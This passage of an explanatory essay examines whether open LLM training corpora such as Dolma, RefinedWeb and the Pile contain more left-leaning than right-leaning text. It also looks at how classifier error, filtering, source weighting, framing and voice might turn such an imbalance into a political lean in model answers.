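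FineWeb-Edu's filter also favors an encyclopedic style. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. The filter's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two similar filters from Nvidia showed a larger effect. Depending on the filter, rewriting raised 5 to 7 percent of the pages from a score of 2 or less to one high enough to be kept.

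An educational filter would probably give a newspaper column on property tax a low score, whichever side it took, and give a university's guide to how the tax works a higher one. Such filters should therefore remove a lot of open argument from both left and right. The remaining text may still lean left in its choice of topics and terms, because academics write much of it and most of them are on the left. But an explanation of tax law has less room for politics than a newspaper column.

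Ceron and colleagues' figures are slight evidence that stricter selection doesn't widen the gap. Left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6 percent of the documents from popular news outlets in OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus, and 79.9 percent in the smaller, more selective corpus for its next stage of training. The comparison is weak because the two corpora are different collections and the second contains little news. Running the same political classifier on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, which are both public, would be a much better test.

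Using language models as judges could also introduce bias. If GPT-4's conversations favor certain political topics or terms, a filter that selects similar pages could favor them too. One model's lean could then affect the next model's training text, even if the people writing the web hadn't changed.

### How often a model sees each source

Developers can also change the balance by repeating text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes repeating pages with higher quality scores more often, which worked better in small-scale tests than only discarding low-scoring pages. Any political preference in the scores then affects how often a page appears in the training data, as well as whether it appears.

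Many developers add Wikipedia, books and academic papers to their web text, and some repeat these sources to give them extra weight. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 political web pages, 600 left-leaning and 400 right-leaning, and the developer adds a small source with 100 political documents:

| Added source | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio | Source's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 1.5 | 0% |
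| Academic papers (80 left, 20 right), used once | 680 | 420 | 1.6 | 9% |
| The same papers, used five times | 1,000 | 500 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Encyclopedia (50 left, 50 right), used five times | 850 | 650 | 1.3 | 33% |

Using the papers once hardly changes the ratio, but using them five times makes them a third of the political text and raises the ratio to 2. Repeating the balanced encyclopedia lowers the ratio. Giving Wikipedia extra weight therefore adds to the imbalance only if Wikipedia leans further left than the web text around it, and studies of its articles mostly find a mild lean.

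Academic papers probably matter less than the table suggests, since few take a political side. Books vary in whether they do. Gururangan and colleagues found that the most common authors in Books3, a large collection of pirated e-books, were British and American, especially writers of romance, mysteries and children's books. Repeating that collection in the training data would mainly teach a model more about fiction.

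### What closed developers don't disclose

All these measurements come from open corpora, copies of published filters or robots.txt files. The companies behind the most popular chatbots don't publish enough for others to repeat the measurements on their own data. Lucy and colleagues found that some developers described their filters too vaguely for others to reproduce them, and some didn't describe them at all.

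A company that follows websites' terms of service could end up with very different news coverage from one that follows only robots.txt files. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an audit of C4, an older corpus built from Common Crawl, which found that robots.txt restricted only 5 percent of the text, while terms of service restricted 45 percent. If a site blocks GPTBot but lets ChatGPT fetch pages on request, its articles can still appear in conversations that OpenAI later uses for training.

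To estimate the political balance of a closed model's training text, an outsider would need to know which old crawls the company kept, which licensed articles it trained on, and how often it repeated each source. Without that information, they can't tell whether a Wall Street Journal editorial appeared in the training text once, ten times or never.

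## How much left-leaning and right-leaning text do training corpora contain?

Every open training corpus that Ceron and colleagues examined contains more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. The pretraining corpora contain between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. About 5 percent of pretraining documents lean either way. The most common topics in a sample of neutral documents were casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic.

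The study first appeared in September 2025, and its latest version covers the training data of three open models. OLMo 3 was trained on Dolma 3 and then on Dolmino 3, a smaller and more selective corpus. Falcon 2 was trained on RefinedWeb, and Pythia on the Pile. The researchers chose models whose training data do not overlap, so that shared datasets could not explain similar results.

### How the count works

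The corpora are too large to classify in full, so the researchers drew random samples. They used reservoir sampling, in which a program reads through the dataset once and holds a fixed number of documents, N. Once it has N documents, it keeps each new document, number i, with probability N/i and drops a random one to make room. This gives every document in the dataset the same chance of being in the final sample.

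An earlier version of the study, built on OLMo 2, tested whether the samples were large enough. A sample of 100,000 documents from Dolma was 4.1 percent left-leaning and 1.5 percent right-leaning, and a sample of 200,000 was 4.3 percent left-leaning and 1.6 percent right-leaning. Sampling error is therefore small, and any serious error must come from the labels.

In the latest version, two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, each labelled every document left, right or neutral. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left or right, it counted as left or right accordingly. If one labelled it left and the other right, the document got Gemma's label.

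To test the models, the researchers started with 4,434 articles from 94 of the most visited American news outlets in 2019. Two annotators with postgraduate degrees in subjects such as political science rated each article from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right), and a third person settled disagreements. This produced 1,148 left-leaning, 627 right-leaning and 2,659 neutral articles. The test used all the slanted articles but only 1,148 of the neutral ones.

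Each model agreed with the human labels about 70 percent of the time. Most of the errors came from labeling slanted articles as neutral, which happened more often with left-leaning articles. Gemma correctly labeled 68 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 50 percent of the left-leaning ones.

### The ratios at each stage of training

Left-leaning documents make up 3.84 percent of Dolma 3 and right-leaning documents 2.17 percent, a ratio of 1.77. OLMo 3's post-training data contain less political text, with about 2.5 percent of documents leaning either way, but the left-to-right ratio is much higher, at 4.5 in the preference-training data and 6.3 in the supervised fine-tuning data.

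If political documents are of average length, Dolma 3 contains roughly 240 gigabytes of slanted text, and the fine-tuning set contains less than 0.1 gigabytes.

The earlier version found higher ratios at most stages:

| Data | Stage | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Pretraining of OLMo 2 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | Later pretraining of OLMo 2 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 3.1 |
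| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 6,089 | 2,676 | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 7,807 | 3,060 | 2.6 |
| SFT mix | Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2 | 2,863 | 242 | 11.8 |
| DPO mix | Preference training of OLMo 2 | 5,792 | 920 | 6.3 |

Both the OLMo data and the classifier changed between versions, so the drop can't be attributed to either change alone. The earlier classifier, one of Meta's Llama models, labelled 14.1 percent of neutral news articles as left-leaning and 5.5 percent as right-leaning. Mistakes like that would inflate the ratio. The ratio of 11.8 is also based on only 242 right-leaning documents, so a few hundred wrong labels could change it a lot.

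### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Two test results make it possible to correct the Dolma 3 figures roughly. Precision is the share of documents labelled left that really are left-leaning. Recall is the share of all left-leaning documents that the classifier finds. For each side,

corrected share = labelled share × precision / recall

On the news articles, Gemma had a precision of 0.865 and a recall of 0.502 for the left, and 0.871 and 0.681 for the right. That gives

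left: 3.84% × 0.865 / 0.502 = 6.6%

right: 2.17% × 0.871 / 0.681 = 2.8%

and the ratio rises from 1.77 to about 2.4. Gemma and Qwen together miss fewer left-leaning documents than Gemma alone, because one "left" against one "neutral" is enough. With the precision and recall of the two combined, the corrected ratio is a little over 2.

This correction assumes that the classifier is as precise on web pages as on news articles, which can't be right. Neutral documents made up 39 percent of the test but make up 94 percent of Dolma 3, so the classifier has many more chances to mistake a neutral document for a slanted one. Gemma gave a political label to 9 percent of the neutral news articles. At that rate it would wrongly label more than 8 percent of Dolma 3, yet the two models together labelled only 6 percent of it as leaning either way. They must mislabel neutral web pages far less often, presumably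 because a page of Python code is easier to recognize as neutral than a report on Congress.

How many fewer is unknown, because the researchers' second test set, made of web documents, contained no neutral ones. If the models mislabelled one neutral page in 100 as left-leaning and none as right-leaning, those pages would make up a quarter of the documents labelled left-leaning in Dolma 3. Without them, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would fall from 1.77 to 1.3. The ratio would fall to 1 only if the models mislabelled nearly two neutral pages in 100 as left-leaning and none as right-leaning. That seems unlikely, given that the models also miss many left-leaning documents. The ratio is therefore probably above 1, but its exact value is much less certain.

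A language model's label for a text can also depend on which party the text names instead of what it argues. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, used language models to repeat an experiment in which people had judged whether political statements were positive, negative or neutral. Naming a party changed the people's judgments only when the party was extreme, but it changed the models' judgments for center-left and center-right parties too. A classifier with this bias might label a neutral report on a Democratic bill as left-leaning.

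American definitions of left and right can also cause British text to be misclassified, and the corpora include a good deal of it. British Conservatives usually support a public health service, but a classifier set up to identify Democratic and Republican viewpoints could label a Conservative's article defending it as progressive. Such errors would raise the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text even if there were no shortage of conservative writers.

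### Blogs and newspapers

Political text in the OLMo 2 data came mostly from blogs, with BlogSpot and WordPress as the largest sources. Ceron and colleagues grouped the 25 most common sources by type and found that, in Dolma, blogs supplied 17 percent of the right-leaning documents and 12 percent of the left-leaning ones. Well-known news outlets supplied 7 percent of the right-leaning documents and 11 percent of the left-leaning ones.

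If those are shares of all the documents on each side, the left-to-right ratio was about 1.9 on the big blogging platforms and 4.3 in the news outlets. Anyone can start a blog, but news outlets hire their writers, so the larger gap in news outlets suggests that careers and hiring explain part of the imbalance. They can't explain all of it, because left-leaning documents also outnumber right-leaning ones on the blogging platforms.

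The sources on each side also differ in kind. The largest sources of left-leaning text were the Guardian and HuffPost. On the right, Dolma had some text from National Review, the Telegraph and the Spectator, but more from the online forum FreeRepublic and the commentary site Townhall. In Dolmino, the more selective corpus, two of the most prominent right-leaning sources were the Institute for Creation Research and Conservapedia, which the researchers describe as fundamentalist Christian resources. A model trained on Dolmino would learn from some right-leaning text but little of the conservatism found in mainstream magazines.

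The prominence of religious sites suggests that a count of political documents captures at least some religious conservatism. In the latest version, Christianity was also one of the main topics that distinguished right-leaning documents from left-leaning ones, along with taxation, gun laws and net neutrality. The distinctive topics of left-leaning documents included minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing.

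### Counting by news outlet

As a check on the classifier, Ceron and colleagues also counted documents from the popular news outlets that they had labelled left-leaning or right-leaning. They matched the web addresses in three pretraining corpora to these outlets:

| Corpus | Documents from left-leaning outlets | Documents from right-leaning outlets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 1.34% | 0.22% | 6.1 |
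| Dolma 3 | 1.09% | 0.20% | 5.5 |
| Dolmino 3 | 0.10% | 0.02% | 4.0 |

These ratios are much higher than those from the classifier, mainly because the list of outlets has 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones. If every outlet supplied the same number of documents, the ratio in each corpus would be 3.7. The average left-leaning outlet supplied about one and a half times as many documents as the average right-leaning one in Dolma 3, and about the same number in Dolmino 3.

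The list covers only popular American outlets, so it leaves out the blogs and smaller sites that supply much of the right's text. It also treats an outlet with 11 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning articles as entirely left-leaning. *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* raises the same objection to labelling articles by publisher, since an outlet on one side may publish an article from the other. The check is also less independent of the classifier than the researchers' term "classifier-free" suggests, because they say at one point in their appendix that they included only documents the classifier had labelled left or right, and at another that they included all documents.

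A different list of outlets gives the opposite result. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's FineWeb figures for 2025, the ratio of strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing text was 0.9. Their measure covers only strongly partisan sources, so it leaves out moderately left-leaning newspapers. The two results are compatible if the left's lead comes mostly from mainstream news and the right has about as much text as the left among more partisan sites. Both lists classify outlets rather than documents, so neither shows how much of the text expresses left-wing or right-wing views.

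### Compared with the public and with people who write

Whether 1.77 is a large imbalance depends on the baseline. In Gallup's polls for 2024, covered in Brenan's *U.S. Political Parties Historically Polarized Ideologically* (2025), 37 percent of American adults called themselves conservative and 25 percent liberal, while most of the rest called themselves moderate. In that year's presidential election, Donald Trump won 49.8 percent of the vote and Kamala Harris 48.3 percent.

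| Baseline | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|
| Self-described liberals and conservatives, US, 2024 | 0.7 |
| Votes for Harris and Trump, 2024 | 1.0 |
| Democrats and Republicans, including people who lean towards a party | 1.1 |
| Dolma 3, as labelled | 1.8 |
| Articles in popular US news outlets, 2019, as labelled by people | 1.8 |
| American professors, 2006 | 3.6 |
| Popular US news outlets, each counted once | 3.7 |
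| American journalists, 2022 | 10.6 |

Dolma 3 underrepresents right-leaning text relative to any measure of the American public's politics. It would need about 80 percent more right-leaning text to match the 2024 vote. But it is far more politically balanced than the professions whose members write for a living.

The match with the news articles is partly a coincidence, because the two ratios come from different labeling methods. The classifier would give the news articles a ratio of about 1.4, since it misses many of the left-leaning ones. When both are labeled the same way, Dolma 3 leans somewhat further left than popular American news did in 2019.

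The public baselines are also imprecise, because many people don't fit neatly on the left or right. A record 45 percent of US adults called themselves independents in 2025 (Jones, 2026, *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents*). *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Gracia, 2026) sorts Americans into nine groups by their political and cultural values instead of by party. No one has published a similar breakdown of a training corpus, so it isn't clear which kinds of conservative are missing.

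### Which issues lean furthest left

A single ratio doesn't show the large differences between issues, so Ceron and colleagues had a language model judge whether each slanted document supported or opposed eight policies, such as restricting migration. When they checked its judgments against people's labels for 200 documents per policy, on average 77 percent of the positions it identified were correct.

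Their counts for OLMo 2's data show how often documents that took a position took the left's:

| Policy | The left's position | Dolma (pretraining) | SFT mix (fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | Support | 80% | 97% |
| Liberal society (minority rights, gender equality) | Support | 79% | 97% |
| Spending restraint | Oppose | 78% | 77% |
| Larger welfare state | Support | 77% | 92% |
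| Free markets and privatization | Oppose | 76% | 71% |
| Open foreign policy | Support | 62% | 86% |
| Restrictive migration policy | Oppose | 59% | 84% |
| Law and order | Oppose | 58% | 69% |

The pretraining text is close to balanced on migration and on law and order, and strongly one-sided on the environment and minority rights. The fine-tuning data are more one-sided on most issues, but not on free markets or spending. In the latest version, the stance was significantly stronger in the fine-tuning data than in the pretraining data on five of the eight policies, and significantly stronger in the preference data on three.

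These percentages cover only documents that the first classifier had placed on the left or right, so any lean in its labels affects them too. The second classifier was least precise on law and order, so some of the apparent balance there could come from wrong labels.

*From Data to Model in Bias (2026)* offers a comparison with another corpus, C4, which Google used to train several models. The researchers had a language model rate text on 15 topics from several political perspectives, or personas, so that the result would not depend on a single viewpoint. They also used equivalence tests to check whether a difference was small enough to count as no difference, since an ordinary test can only fail to find a difference.

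Their results agree with those of Ceron and colleagues on social issues. They found that C4 leans clearly left on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights. But they found economic topics relatively balanced, whereas three-quarters of the position-taking documents in Dolma opposed free-market policies. The corpora, topics and methods all differ, so each result could be right for its own corpus. The evidence that web text leans left is stronger for social questions than for economic ones.

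### Do models share their corpus's positions?

Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in each dataset with those of the model trained on it, using Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. This is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Each comparison has eight points, one for each policy.

| Model | Training data | r | Confidence interval |
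|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base model | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, base model | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, final version | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
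| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average is 0.88. The result for Pythia is not statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many unusable answers. The correlations for the other models are high enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

They are still weaker evidence than they look, because the left supports four of the policies as worded and opposes the other four. A left-leaning corpus will therefore score high on the first four and low on the rest, and so will a left-leaning model, regardless of why it leans left.

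Suppose scores run from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favor). On four policies the left supports, a corpus scores 0.6 twice and 0.4 twice. On four policies the left opposes, it scores −0.6 twice and −0.4 twice. Suppose a model's scores have the same signs but the strengths swapped, so that it scores 0.4 where the corpus scores 0.6, −0.6 where the corpus scores −0.4, and so on. The model's scores are weakest where the corpus's are strongest, but the correlation between them is still 0.92, the same as between OLMo 3's base model and Dolma 3.

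So a high correlation across these eight policies shows little more than that the corpus and the model both lean left. A better test would score every policy in the same political direction and check whether a model leans furthest left on the issues where its corpus does, though eight policies would be very few for that.

Two issues provide a little evidence that models take on the balance of their corpus, though two are too few to establish it. Most of the datasets have their weakest stance on law and order, and most of the models have no strong preference on that issue. On migration, the earlier counts found that only 54 percent of the Pile documents that took a position opposed restrictions, and Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, was the only model to support restrictions slightly.

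The correlations also cannot show which corpus a model's stances came from, because the corpora are too similar. The stances of the four pretraining corpora correlate with each other at an average of 0.96, so OLMo 3 would probably match RefinedWeb almost as well as it matches the corpus it was trained on.

### Supreme Court cases

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, avoided having only eight points by using 32 questions about US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, guns and voting rights. Between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had answered each question in earlier surveys, so the researchers could test whether models resemble their training text more than they resemble the public.

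For each case, they searched five corpora for documents containing keywords such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties. Meta's Llama 3 70B model rated each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly supportive). The researchers then prompted eight models 30 times per case for an opinion, using six versions of the question, and recorded how often each model's answers agreed with the Court.

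The answers of two versions of an early OLMo model correlated with Dolma, the corpus they were pretrained on, at 0.57 and 0.63. These correlations are lower than those Ceron and colleagues found, but they are based on four times as many data points. Most models' answers did not correlate significantly with the public's. For both OLMo versions and GPT-4o, the match with Dolma was significantly closer than the match with Democrats, Republicans or the public as a whole.

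This supports the idea that models take their positions from training text rather than public opinion, but it doesn't show that the text leans left. The ratings measure support for the Court's decisions, both liberal and conservative, and the researchers didn't convert those ratings into a left-to-right ratio. The number of documents per case also varied, from 57 to 2,005 in Dolma.

The other models' results weaken the case that the match comes from a particular corpus. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma also matched Dolma significantly, although their developers don't disclose what they were trained on. Llama 3 70B matched RedPajama, an open stand-in for its training data, at 0.53 and Democratic respondents at 0.48, a difference too small for the researchers to say which match was stronger. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched none of the three corpora that most other models matched.

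Xu and colleagues found no significant match between OLMo's answers and its post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues found their highest correlation there. A shortage of relevant text probably explains much of the difference, since the fine-tuning data had relevant documents for only 15 of Xu and colleagues' 32 cases, and the preference data for only 10. A dataset with nothing about a case could still affect a model's answer to it by shifting the model's general outlook, which a keyword search would miss.

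## How could an imbalance in text become a lean in answers?

A model trained on more left-leaning than right-leaning text could come to lean left in at least three ways. It could repeat the positions that appear most often in its training text. It could learn to write like educated people and pick up their politics along with their style. Or it could learn one side's words for an issue as the normal ones. The last two could make a model lean left even if its corpus had equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents.

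### Frequency

Models learn how common each word is in their corpus early in pretraining, as *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found with the Pythia models.

As an illustration, suppose that political positions work like words. A question has one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and the model's odds of giving the left-leaning one equal the left-to-right ratio in its corpus, r. The outcome then also depends on the temperature, T, a setting that controls how strongly the program favors the more probable choice:

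share of left-leaning answers = r^(1/T) / (r^(1/T) + 1)

At a temperature of 1, the program picks each answer at a rate equal to its probability. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between any two answers, and at temperatures near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely one.

| Left-to-right ratio | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
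| 1.1 | 52% | 55% | 100% |
| 1.77 (Dolma 3) | 64% | 76% | 100% |
| 4.3 (news outlets in Dolma) | 81% | 95% | 100% |

The table shows how a small majority in the text could become near-unanimity in the answers. Its last two ratios come from Ceron and colleagues' counts, but the percentages don't predict what any real model would do. Real answers run to hundreds of words, temperature acts on each word instead of on the position as a whole, and an answer can also give both sides.

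Favoring the most likely answer makes sense for questions of fact. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that if a model correctly estimates that an answer has a 64 percent chance of being right, it will make the fewest mistakes by giving that answer every time. On a question of opinion, the same approach means the view with 36 percent of the probability never appears.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether models exaggerate the majority view in their training data. They took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and had a program reword some of them in 25 ways each. They then trained three base models on mixtures of the two parties' answers, from 0 to 100 percent Democratic in steps of ten. On the questions covered in training, a model trained on mostly Democratic answers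 agreed with Democrats even more often than its training examples did, and the same happened with Republicans.

Liu and colleagues still found the exaggeration when they compared the full set of probabilities, so it doesn't come only from picking the most likely answer. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions that the training didn't cover, the models still moved towards the majority, but by a smaller amount.

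Every training example in this experiment took a side on a survey question, which weakens it as evidence about web text. In Dolma 3, only about 6 percent of documents lean left or right, and few of those answer a question directly. The experiment shows that models can exaggerate a majority in their training data, but not that pretraining makes them do so.

### Voice

A base model continues a text in whatever voice the text suggests, so the politics of a chatbot's answers could depend on whose writing those answers resemble.

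In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns during pretraining to imitate a huge range of characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a version of this account in which the assistant combines fragments of many people's characters and inherits its values from them.

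Developers train assistants to sound informed, careful and polite. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models write formally even when the prompt specifies no setting. Their style is then close to their style for news and school settings, with even more hedging words such as "perhaps". Many people who write like this for a living are journalists and academics, and both groups lean left.

Suppose a corpus has 500 left-leaning and 500 right-leaning documents. Careful, educated writers produced 300 of them, 200 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning. The other 700 include 300 that lean left and 400 that lean right. The corpus is balanced, but a model that answers like the careful writers will draw on text that leans left by 2 to 1.

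*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides the best evidence that this can happen. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on short stories in which one person helps another. A cup or a sweatshirt linked the helper to an elite university, such as Stanford, or a less selective one, such as Middle Tennessee State. When the other person was confused, helpers from one group used a comparison to otters and helpers from the other used one to octopuses. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn.

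In ordinary chats afterwards, the model copied the elite helpers' habit 49.6 percent of the time and the other helpers' habit 21.7 percent. The researchers had added the university names last, so the two groups didn't differ in any other way.

A second experiment used moral views. In every set of stories, some characters argued for putting future generations first and others for helping people alive today. When the elite characters favored future generations, 54.8 percent of the model's free-form answers did too. That share was 21.1 percent when the elite characters favored people alive today, and 27.5 percent when universities were assigned at random. The same two positions could therefore lead to quite different answers depending on who held them.

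The experiments didn't involve party politics, and the stories mentioned the universities far more often than a normal story would. But if assistants resemble graduates of elite universities, they should lean left, as most such graduates in Chinoy and Koenen's data did.

But an educated voice doesn't always bring left-wing views. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 150 answers about music from someone with a snobbish love of classical music. The model then gave right-wing answers about transgender people but moved left on the environment. The researchers attribute this to a snobbish music professor having no obvious place on the political scale.

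Graham and colleagues also trained models on 200 answers about economics. Market-friendly answers moved the model to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Even a balanced set of answers moved it to the right. The researchers take this to mean that economics itself has right-wing associations. It could also mean that GPT-4.1 started on the left and balanced text pulled it towards the center.

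Text about one subject can change a model's answers about another. A model trained on text that is balanced on migration could still give left-leaning answers about it if that text leans left on the environment and minority rights.

### Framing

Any answer about people who live in a country without permission needs a term for them. "Undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" can refer to the same people, but the two terms suggest different policies. If one side's term is the usual one in a model's training text, the model will tend to use it even in answers that are meant to be neutral.

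In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured how much such words changed ten models' answers on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They wrote two versions of each question that differed only in their politically loaded terms. Answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, in the direction the words suggested. Questions that included one side's assumptions, such as pressure on public services or the economic benefits of migration, had a larger effect of 1.14 points.

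Changing only the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2 percent for the three closed ones. Most of the closed models' reversals came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna when it had to choose from fixed answers.

A model's own words could have a similar effect to the users' words. A model writes one word at a time, predicting each from the text so far, including what it has already written. An answer about firearms that has used the phrase "gun violence" is more likely to go on to discuss victims and restrictions, while one that started with "self-defense" is more likely to discuss rights.

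An answer can also lean through its choice of issues. Rozado compiled two-word phrases that one party's members of Congress use much more than the other's. The Democrats' list includes "minimum wage", "voting rights" and "gun violence", and the Republicans' includes "southern border", "religious freedom" and "government spending". If someone asks a chatbot what the country's main problems are, the answer could favor one party's issues without expressing an opinion.

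Framing could produce a lean even if each side wrote the same amount. If, as Hobart argues, conservatives answer progressive proposals in progressives' own terms, their articles add to the count of right-leaning documents but also make those terms more common.

One of Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' results doesn't fit this mechanism well. Compared with questions from national election surveys, wording from the side liberal users tend to take moved answers by an average of 0.74 points, while wording from the other side moved them by 0.23. These averages combine changes in terms with changes in assumptions. If models already treated the left's framing as neutral, adding more of it should have changed little. The comparison is rough, though, because the survey questions differed in more than the loaded words.

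### Which parties' writing models predict best

If conservative text is scarce in training corpora, models should be worse at predicting it. Researchers can test this by calculating the perplexity of each text:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P)

Here L is the number of tokens in the text, and P is the probability the model gives to the whole text. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product, P, is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

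In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured how well ten language models predicted political texts in 37 languages. The models were five base models from Google, Alibaba and Meta and the assistant version of each. The texts were party programs since 2018, debates in national parliaments since 2022, and European Parliament speeches from 2009 to 2011. Longer texts are easier to predict, so they matched the lengths of the parties' texts for the programs and national debates. In most languages, how well a model predicted a text depended significantly on which party it came from.

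To combine countries with different parties, Lerner and Yvon ranked five party families by how well each model predicted their programs, in ten languages. A family scored 4 for coming first and 0 for coming last, so a model that favored no family would give each an average of 2. Their scores, averaged over the five models of each type, are:

| Party family | Base models | Assistant versions |
|---|---|---|
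| Socialist and other left | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Social democratic | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Liberal | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Conservative | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The models predicted social democrats best and nationalists worst, which fits the claim that right-wing text is scarce. But they predicted conservatives better than the average party family, and better than both liberals and the parties to the left of the social democrats. This was true of all ten models.

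The European Parliament data are a stricter test, because each sentence exists in 21 languages and every group's speeches are in all of them. These are the perplexities for the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B:

| Group | Politics | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| European United Left/Nordic Green Left | Radical left | 19.7 |
| Socialists and Democrats | Center-left | 17.7 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | Green and regionalist | 21.0 |
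| Alliance of Liberals and Democrats | Liberal | 20.6 |
| European People's Party | Center-right | 17.8 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | Conservative | 21.6 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | Eurosceptic right | 17.9 |
| Members of no group | Many far right | 21.7 |

The model predicted the center-right as well as the center-left, and the Greens nearly as badly as the far right. Perplexity therefore didn't rise steadily from left to right, as it should have if right-wing text were simply scarce. Lerner and Yvon conclude that models favor the large traditional parties over smaller ones, although the model predicted the small Eurosceptic group almost as well as the two largest.

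The Portuguese results are also mixed. The program of the far-right party Chega was the hardest for every model to predict, but the party's speeches in parliament were about as hard to predict as those of the conservative CDS and of Livre, a green party on the left.

Perplexity also reflects style, vocabulary and subject matter, so a party may score badly because its writing is unusual rather than because its opinions are rare. Large parties have often governed, and their texts probably resemble the official documents and news reports that are common online. The results also don't transfer directly to American conservatives.

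The differences still have practical effects, since models tended to produce worse translations for the European Parliament groups whose speeches they predicted worse. The groups ranked almost exactly the same in the assistant versions as in their base models, so the differences already existed after pretraining. But a model that predicts a social democratic program well doesn't necessarily argue for it.

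### Two percent of a very large corpus

The main argument against a shortage of conservative text is that the corpora are so large. The first version of Dolma contained 3 trillion tokens, according to *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024). If 2 percent of a corpus that size leans right, as in Dolma 3, that is 60 billion tokens, or about 45 billion words. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 300 years to read that much. The 60 billion tokens are also slightly more than the 54 billion that Luo and colleagues collected for their language model of 1913.

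What a model learns about a subject probably depends more on the amount of text about it than on that text's share of the corpus. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied simple facts that link two names, such as a country and its currency. The more often the two names appeared together in the training data, the more cleanly the model represented the fact, and above a certain threshold the representation was nearly perfect. Larger models seemed to need far fewer examples. Political views are more complicated than these facts, but the main conservative positions on tax or abortion must appear in the corpora very many times.

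Lerner and Yvon's figures also support this argument. Llama 3.1 70B's worst perplexity, 21.7 on the members of no group, was better than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's best, 25.1 on the center-right. But the relative gap between the best and worst groups didn't shrink as the model grew.

If models leaned left because they had learned too little about conservative views, larger models should lean less, since they learn more from their training text. The evidence is mixed. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that larger models leaned further left on questions from a German voting advice application. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which had models vote on bills from the US Congress, Llama 3.1 8B was closer to the Democrats and Llama 3.1 70B to the Republicans. Neither result suggests that a gap in learning is the main cause, because filling the gap should reduce the left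 lean, not increase it or turn it into a right lean.

### Knowing a view and adopting it

A model can explain a view accurately when a prompt calls for it without having adopted that view. Adopting a view here means giving it when nobody has asked for a particular side. Similarly, a civics teacher may be able to explain the case for school vouchers perfectly and still oppose them.

Models have learned a good deal of conservative thought. Hobart notes in Capital Gains that a user can have ChatGPT rewrite the local news according to the principles of Theodore Roosevelt's Bull Moose Party. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, every model tested moved in the intended direction when the prompt gave it a right-wing authoritarian character. Left-libertarian characters had less consistent effects on the smaller models' economic answers.

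This is also why the essays a model writes on request are poor evidence of the views it has adopted. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that answers were much less one-sided when users asked for information or an opinion than when they asked for help with writing. The paper argues that writing tasks mostly measure whether the model follows instructions.

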